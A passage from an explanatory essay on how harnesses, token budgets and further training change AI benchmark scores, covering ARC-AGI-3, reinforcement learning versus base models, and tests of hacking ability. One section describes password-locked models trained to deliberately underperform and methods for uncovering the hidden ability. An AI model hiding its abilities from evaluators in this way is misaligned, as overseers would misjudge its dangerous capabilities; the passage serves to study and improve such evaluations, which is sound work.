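| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little. More surprisingly, in the left-hand column Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort it may think in private instead, and the harness discards private reasoning.

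In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort at "none", when there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain therefore probably came from how the adapter handles the history of the game.

The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

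Even in the Standard harness, Astra did far better than earlier models, partly because it took good notes. The harness provided space for notes, and Astra worked out what to write there, inventing a compact shorthand for each game. In one game with extending arms, its plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour.

### Whose 99.9%?

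OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the same model scored only 62.7% in the benchmark's own Standard harness. Constantin adds that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. News coverage, including from Constantin's own outlet, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

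The objection to that comparison is sound, but the headline is overstated. In the Standard harness, on the semi-private games, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37 points. ARC Prize hasn't published a semi-private score for Sol in the adapter, so nobody can fully divide the credit between model and harness. But Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with much the same features, which suggests that retained reasoning and compaction help little unless the model can use them well.

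In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive and is pleased that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long argued for. But he doesn't think success on ARC-AGI-3 proves general intelligence, because nobody knows how robust this modeling ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also denies that a near-perfect score proves general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Changing the harness would not answer this objection, which is about how well the games represent other tasks.

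Newer models show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The difference between the two models shrinks from 20.5 points in the Standard harness to 2.5 in the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness, so the Standard scores alone would place Astra second, despite its perfect score in the adapter.

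The Standard harness measures how well a model plays when its notes are its only lasting memory. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to play well this way, and it is a real skill. But a low score doesn't show that a model can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The adapter score is better evidence of whether it can. It is also closer to what customers get, since OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and its coding agent.

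### Harnesses that help with the thinking

Some harnesses do much more than preserve the model's reasoning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. If a game scored below 80, Schema reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the score a little.

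Credit is harder to assign here than with the adapter. Sol still had to discover the rules of each game, and Schema's designers didn't change Sol's weights. But they decided that it should form hypotheses, write them as code and test them. A model that plays well only when someone else has organised its investigation lacks part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

A good harness can also make up for limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model with 176 billion weights to run on one graphics card without internet access. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files to reread when their context window filled up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design, training and engineering choices, and one submission switched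 to further-trained weights after six hours, so the result isn't due to the harness alone.

### When the model writes its own harness

One way to avoid rewarding human advice is to have the model design the harness. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added programs to fight guards, predict their patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw.

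*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested this systematically. Each model received a coding environment, the rules for connecting to the games, and almost nothing else. It had to write a complete harness, which then ran the same model on five practice games. The model could revise its code after seeing the results, and again after a second round. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on 20 other public games, whose results the model never saw. They repeated the whole process three times for each of nine combinations of model and effort setting, which produced 27 separate series of harnesses.

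The first versions of the harnesses averaged 24.5% on the 20 games, with scores from 0% to 97%. GPT-6 Astra's final harnesses scored between 92.6% and 97.6%, while all of Claude Sonnet 5's scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40% at their higher effort settings.

Two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 points on the other 20. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit on those 20 games. Fifteen harnesses improved and 12 got worse. Some of these changes must be noise, since the scores from ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points.

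One of the failures repeated the mistake in the official harness. Sol's first version linked each request to the previous response. Sol then switched to independent requests with a limited memory, which cut the cost from $31 to $7 per game, but the score fell from 44% to 22%. Another Sol harness rose from 29% to 54% after one revision to how it managed memory, observations and its action budget.

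The models could have kept an earlier version, but they never did. When Lehmann and Vahdati always picked the version with the best practice score, the average gain rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but the higher gain suggests that the models were worse at recognising a bad revision than at writing a good one.

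With GPT-5.6 Sol, the public games now cover almost the whole range of harnesses:

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness, July 2026 | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained and history compacted | 38.3% |
| Written by Sol itself (20 of the 25 games) | 41.9% |
| Schema, designed by people | 95.35% |

The third figure is the average of three final harnesses at the second-highest effort setting, and the others don't all use the same settings either, so small differences are unreliable. The jump to 95% is too big to be explained by different settings. It shows that Sol could play these games well but couldn't reliably design the harness it needed. Lehmann and Vahdati caution that the human designers had other advantages. For example, their harnesses kept the complete record of play available, and some designers had used the full public set to choose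 between designs.

A harness the model has written is still a peripheral while the model is playing, since another model could use the same code. But the model deserves credit for the design, just as it does for the steps in its chain of thought. If Astra scores 95% in a harness of its own, nobody can object that an engineer told it how to explore. The score also measures something different from a person's score, because the model had five practice games and time to write software, and a person who walks into the testing centre has neither. The model may also do little of the playing itself. Opus 5's harnesses mostly ran code it had written beforehand, and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game.

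When a model writes its own harness, a low score is harder to interpret, because the model may be a bad designer or a bad player. Lehmann and Vahdati separated these causes by swapping harnesses between models. Two smaller OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, still played badly in harnesses that Sol had written, so poor play was at least part of their problem. Sol scored near zero in Sonnet's harnesses, so Sonnet's designs were at fault. Lehmann and Vahdati didn't test Sol in harnesses written by Terra or Luna, so those two may also be bad designers.

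### Software tasks

On software tasks, the harness can matter much less. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. It kept the models fixed and compared automatically revising the harness over five rounds with leaving the harness alone and trying each task five times.

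A single attempt in the original harness solved 68.2% of the tasks on average across Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Five rounds of revision without access to the correct results left the average at 67.4%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. When the models instead made five attempts in the original harness and picked the one they judged best, they solved 72.3% on average.

In a second set of runs, the researchers let both methods use the tasks' own tests to check answers. A single attempt solved 67.6% of tasks in the original harness and 69.7% in the revised one. When any of five attempts could count, the figures were 82.0% in the original harness and 79.0% in the revised one. The extra attempts therefore account for the 11-point gain from a single attempt in the original harness to five in the revised one.

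The same paper reports the opposite result for ARC-AGI-3, where revising the harness for each game produced scores 80% higher than using the same budget to refine attempts in a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the games leave more room for improvement, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback as the agent plays. On Terminal-Bench, models already solved two thirds of the tasks with the starting harness, so a better harness had less to improve.

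## Does further training uncover an ability or create one?

A harness can raise a model's score without changing the model, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so when a fine-tuned model succeeds where the original failed, it isn't obvious what the original lacked. The original may have had the ability and needed only a habit or a cue to use it, in which case the training served as a peripheral. Or the training may have taught the model something new, in which case the original's failure was one of cognition.

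*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) illustrates the same problem for prompts. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator can reveal that it knows French, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the knowledge. Training data can also reveal existing knowledge or supply it, and it is hard to tell which because nobody has a full list of what a model learned from its original training text.

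To judge whether an ability was already there, researchers look for several signs, which can conflict: the original model sometimes succeeds when given many attempts, a little data or a small change to the weights is enough to produce the ability, or the gain extends to tasks outside the training.

### Success over many attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model gets a problem right on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that is right 2% of the time fails 98% of single attempts. Its chance of failing 128 times in a row is 0.98^128, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts.

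Testers don't know p, and making exactly k attempts gives them only a yes or a no for each problem. A less noisy method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

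A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can do this by running 128 programs against a set of tests, but a student has to hand in a single answer. The choice of k is also arbitrary. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1%, so a tester would probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. With an astronomically large k, even random text would eventually contain the solution.

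### Base models that catch up

The main dispute is about *reinforcement learning*, the method developers use to make reasoning models. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A *base model* has learned to predict text but hasn't had this further training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and an 8-billion-weight Llama. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems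 of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

Longer training widened the gap. These are the scores of the 7-billion-weight model on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
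| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt, but left it unable to solve about 43 problems it could solve before. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more reliably without giving it new ways to reason. *Distillation*, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k, so a new ability can evidently show up in pass@k.

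Their claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark is too strong. When they compared six reinforcement learning methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models solved slightly more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each. Even a trained model that solves fewer problems in total may have learned to solve some that the base model couldn't, while losing the ability to solve others.

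Reinforcement learning might be limited to what the base model can already do for a simple reason. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO, the most common method, scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per group and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each, this happens more than 99% of the time.

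Cai and colleagues therefore ran three rounds of training. In each, they gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what they could solve, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while reinforcement learning alone left it 0.5 points below. By that measure the procedure created an ability, but about 60 worked problems is so little teaching that it looks more like a reminder. The solutions may have taught the models methods they lacked, or may only have made them more likely to use approaches they rarely tried.

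### Lucky guesses and longer training

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. A high pass@1024 could therefore partly reflect luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had a smaller model judge the reasoning several times, and checked some of its hardest judgements by hand. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. There was little difference on easier benchmarks, because the base model solved those problems with correct reasoning within a few tries.

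Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They removed AIME problems that the 7-billion-weight base model could guess without reasoning, and read its successful solutions to the hardest of the rest. They reached a clear verdict on six of these problems, and the model had solved five of them at least once by valid reasoning. Six problems are very few, but they also found the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck. The judge in the other study may also have been strict with base models, because it required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and base models often write less.

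Wen and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, rewarding correct answers makes sound reasoning more common. The main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so sound attempts earn above-average rewards. This only works if the model already reasons soundly some of the time. The proof therefore explains how training could make a rare ability reliable, a possibility Yue and colleagues don't deny.

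Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues report that prolonged reinforcement learning produced new reasoning patterns. They suggest that earlier experiments often covered a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Wen and colleagues note, however, that the ProRL team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Judging by the table above, more steps on one subject can make coverage worse, so the variety of problems may matter more than the length of training. Most of these experiments also use models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and the largest companies' training runs may behave differently.

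### Better answers without more training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more likely, choosing more carefully among the answers a base model already gives should provide some of the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which favours answers that were already likely.

Suppose a model gives one solution a probability of 40%, and two others, which share a different opening, 30% each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the first solution's share to 61%. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens one token at a time. It would choose the shared opening 84% of the time, because the two solutions that begin with it total 60%, and so end up with one of the less likely solutions.

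Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their software picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep the version the model finds more probable. It never sees the correct answer. These are the results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that specialises in mathematics:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (short programs) |
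|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On MATH500, the new sampling method recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%, so much of what training seemed to add was available by changing one setting. The new method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but a later version, *Power-SMC* (2026), is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

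But the method doesn't work as well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on AIME problems and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. But reinforcement learning raised their 4-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which of the trained model's choices mattered. They let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. That word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the extra problems.

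The 90.5% is less conclusive. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 interventions per answer, which could supply much of the solution. The base model solved only 14.7% when the researchers instead inserted its own preferred token at the points of disagreement. The trained model's choices were evidently better, but it is unclear whether making them takes new mathematical ability or just a better sense of when to use old methods. To support the second view, Zhang and colleagues cite Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who added the behaviour of reasoning models to base models and concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use steps, such as checking and backtracking, that base models can already perform.

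### Are new combinations new abilities?

If training teaches a model to combine skills it already has, whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how finely one divides skills. Long multiplication combines single-digit addition and multiplication, but someone who can do both still has to learn it. If skills are divided finely enough, even writing an original proof counts as combining old ones, because the proof is a new arrangement of familiar words.

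In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods they taught a small Qwen model. They invented an arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols and two kinds of problem. The first is to carry out a series of operations, which suits working forwards. The second is to find the number a series started from, which suits working backwards. They taught some copies one method and others both, then gave them all reinforcement learning on longer problems.

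Before the reinforcement learning, all the copies scored about 80% on short problems. After it, the copies that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60% on longer problems, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%. The copies that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method to use for which problem. They also became more accurate at carrying out the methods, but no copy invented a method it hadn't been taught. Because the starting scores were equal, they couldn't be used to predict which copies would respond well to training.

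Studies of combining skills have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. They also scored near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-weight model scored 78%, compared with 58%. Models may need to practise combining skills as well as using each one.

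The three-part problems were also longer, so some of the gain may come from handling length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates length from solution structure using Countdown, a number game in which a player might make 50 from 3, 5 and 7 with (3 + 7) × 5. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and problems whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. They remained unreliable on some structures even when the number of nested steps was the same.

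The type of training matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), models trained to imitate correct answers tended to repeat familiar patterns when given new combinations, while reinforcement learning improved performance on those combinations. This makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning only repeats what the base model already does. However, most of these gains are in average accuracy, and the base models might have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

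### How little training is enough?

Many developers assume that quick gains from further training come from abilities the model already had. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a base model to a Formula 1 car whose team makes it much faster over a season by adjusting everything except the chassis and engine. It points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can achieve more in mathematics than training on millions of worked examples.

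The number of training problems understates the amount of training, though. Yue and colleagues used only 2,000 problems in the experiment in the table above, but they trained for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, for a total of about 460,000 attempts.

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that training 10 to 100 of a model's weights, chosen at random, could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each weight takes 16 bits to store, 100 weights can hold as much information as about 200 letters of text. That could be enough to point a model to the right method, but not to teach it a subject.

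A later measure counts the information a model absorbs from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start with how surprising the model finds each correct answer before training on it. An answer to which it gave a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one to which it gave 93% costs about a tenth of a bit. They subtract the average cost of new examples after training, and add up the differences:

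Excess description length = sum over the training examples of (cost before training on the example − average cost after all training)

Two hypothetical models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per question, and both finish training at 0.1 bits. The first improves fully after a single example and absorbs 0.9 bits of information from training. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples and absorbs about 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably already knew the answers and only had to learn what the questioner wanted.

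*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and reports that uncovering an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from one example unlocked much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked this pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

Still, a small amount of information can be new. A door code is only a few bits, but someone who doesn't know it can't open the door. A low figure shows that little was missing, which is what matters for judging how easily others could unlock a dangerous skill, but training may still have added something. A high figure can also mislead, because the measure depends on the training method, and an inefficient method may need a lot of data to uncover something simple.

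### Hiding an ability on purpose

Researchers can test methods of uncovering abilities more directly if they know what a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues made *password-locked models*, which do a task well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They locked the abilities to program, do mathematics, find mistakes in code and answer multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover them without the password. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *The Elicitation Game*, using both ordinary locked models and a version designed to resist recovery.

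| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but not on programming in the resistant models |
| Steering (changing the model's internal activity) | Failed on multiple-choice questions |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | Often recovered most of the ability from one example when answers were long; multiple-choice questions took a few hundred |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Beat the weaker model, but often fell well short of the full ability |
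| Reinforcement learning | Recovered most of the ability in programming and finding mistakes, but did poorly in mathematics when the locked model's attempts were very bad |

Combining techniques also helped. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and developers already use it in some safety tests. But in the first study, fine-tuning on reference answers never fully recovered one known ability, finding mistakes in code, probably because the model couldn't imitate those answers well.

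Gains from training a locked model often spread to other subjects. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training on either programming or mathematics helped unlock both, even when each had its own password. Broad improvement after a little narrow training is therefore a fairly good sign that the ability was already there, but it isn't proof, because a newly learned skill can also help with other tasks. A lack of spread is even weaker evidence that the ability was missing, since training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

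### How well do locked models represent natural ones?

In some ways, a locked ability is probably easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well before locking them, so the hidden skill was recently learned and prominent. The lock was also a simple password rule, whereas a natural obstacle may depend on the context in complicated ways. When they built the lock into a tiny model from the start of training instead of adding it afterwards, unlocking took two to four times as much data, but still not very much.

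Reinforcement learning also had an advantage because most of the locked models still made plausible attempts without the password, and some of those attempts succeeded and earned a reward. If a model never tries the right approach, the method has nothing to reinforce, which is the problem Cai and colleagues identified in ordinary training.

Natural cases can also be easier, because nobody has trained the model to do badly. Kojima's prompt, "Let's think step by step", worked without any further training. Researchers can use locked models to learn which techniques can work, but the number of examples needed to unlock one is a poor estimate of how many a natural case would take.

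The hardest natural case would be an ability beyond human level. Fine-tuning worked best when the model had good answers to copy, but people couldn't write those answers for a task that only the model can do. Testers would have to rely on weaker examples or reinforcement learning, the techniques that most often left part of a known ability hidden.

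## How far do tests of dangerous abilities fall short of what a model can do?

Researchers know what a password-locked model can do because they hid the ability themselves. Nobody knows this about a new commercial model, so testers can only compare the results of an ordinary effort at elicitation with those of a more thorough one. The difference is called the *elicitation gap*. Any measured gap is a minimum, because an even better effort might raise the score further. Measured gaps range from almost nothing to a sevenfold increase in the length of hacking tasks a model can complete.

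### Improvements measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted ways of improving a finished model into five kinds and made an early attempt to compare them.

| Kind of improvement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none in translation |
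| Prompting | Having the model write out its steps | About 9 on school maths |
| Scaffolding | A harness that lets the model test its code and explore alternatives | Over 10 on short programs |
| Choosing among answers | A trained checker rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on school maths |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on two hard benchmarks; about 5 on two easier ones |

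The *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it needs compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′ / C.

AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, is a good example because it came in several sizes. The version with 1 billion weights solved 6.7% of problems. A version with 300 million weights solved 7.5% once its developers had improved its fine-tuning and its way of choosing which answers to submit. The larger version took about six times as much compute to train, so the improvements helped at least as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. The same improvements raised the larger version's score from 6.7% to 12.2%.

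Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough, though. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from the papers that introduced the techniques rather than running experiments, and researchers have a strong incentive to report tests that flatter their own technique. The figure for written steps is probably too high, because the largest model in that comparison had received too little training for its size, and data from newer models gave much lower estimates. A gain can also be high because extra training does little for a task, so that even a small improvement from a technique produces a large figure.

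The measured effect of elicitation also depends on the tasks chosen, because better elicitation helps most on tasks just out of a model's reach, and little on tasks that are trivial or far too hard. METR measured the effect of its own elicitation work for its 2024 guide and warned that it might have picked tasks too closely matched to the level of the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the effect.

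The method also doesn't work for many agents. A model that can't run code or browse the web will fail some tasks however much training it has had, so no C′ exists. Many tests of dangerous abilities have this problem, and their results are given as plain scores before and after a change.

### Hacking tests and token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks in practice systems. Many are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness and use it to retrieve hidden text. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use, to save money and keep results comparable. The cap seemed harmless until late 2025, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens.

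AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular raised the token caps, in AISI's case to 50 million per attempt. The harness used compaction so the model could continue after its context window filled up. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones.

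Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. Finding a model's ceiling is therefore expensive, but plenty of attackers could afford a single long attempt. At the 50-million limit, the average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60.

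AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how a larger token budget changes a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolation.

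A token cap limits models most on long, hard tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would need. In AISI's data on hacking and METR's on software, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. One of AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

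The token budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

AISI nevertheless keeps the lower cap for its regular measurements. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the cap caused all its failures on that task.

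A token budget is a peripheral, but a model needs ability to use 50 million tokens well. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on the model.

### Where more room changes little

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking by giving six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

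| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

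HealthBench is the clearest case of a small gap. Its score barely moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is much less certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already let models use many tokens. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro have used limits from about half a million to 16 million tokens, so a tester at the low end could still miss much of what a model can do.

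Some of the improvement came from repeated guessing. Models could submit an answer up to 999 times, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a binary task as solved if any submission was right. In half of the runs, the models also learned whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

As with pass@k, extra attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise a success. A hacker usually can, so a model that keeps trying until an attack works is a realistic threat. Even the score without feedback counts the best submission, which somebody has to pick out. When McFadyen and colleagues marked only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

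### How much of Mythos was the model?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company restricted access and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to secure their software with the model. Critics suspected exaggeration, and any leap could also have come partly from better harnesses or more spending.

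Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index of skill at exploiting flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The index doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because different organisations ran the benchmarks with different setups. Comparisons within one setup are more useful. CyScenarioBench tests complete attacks, and its developer told Epoch AI that results are comparable between companies. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. On AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time with a simple scaffold and a low cap of 2.5 million tokens, so neither a sophisticated scaffold nor a large token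 budget can explain that result.

Results from AISI's cyber ranges suggest the same, though less strongly. Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. It also completed the second range, which no other model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. These results come from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5 in Epoch AI's index, so some of the disagreement comes from people using one name for two models.

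Most of the gain in exploiting flaws therefore seems to come from the model. The gain in finding them is harder to attribute. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have found flaws that earlier models couldn't, but a large increase in spending would also uncover more flaws, even with an old model.

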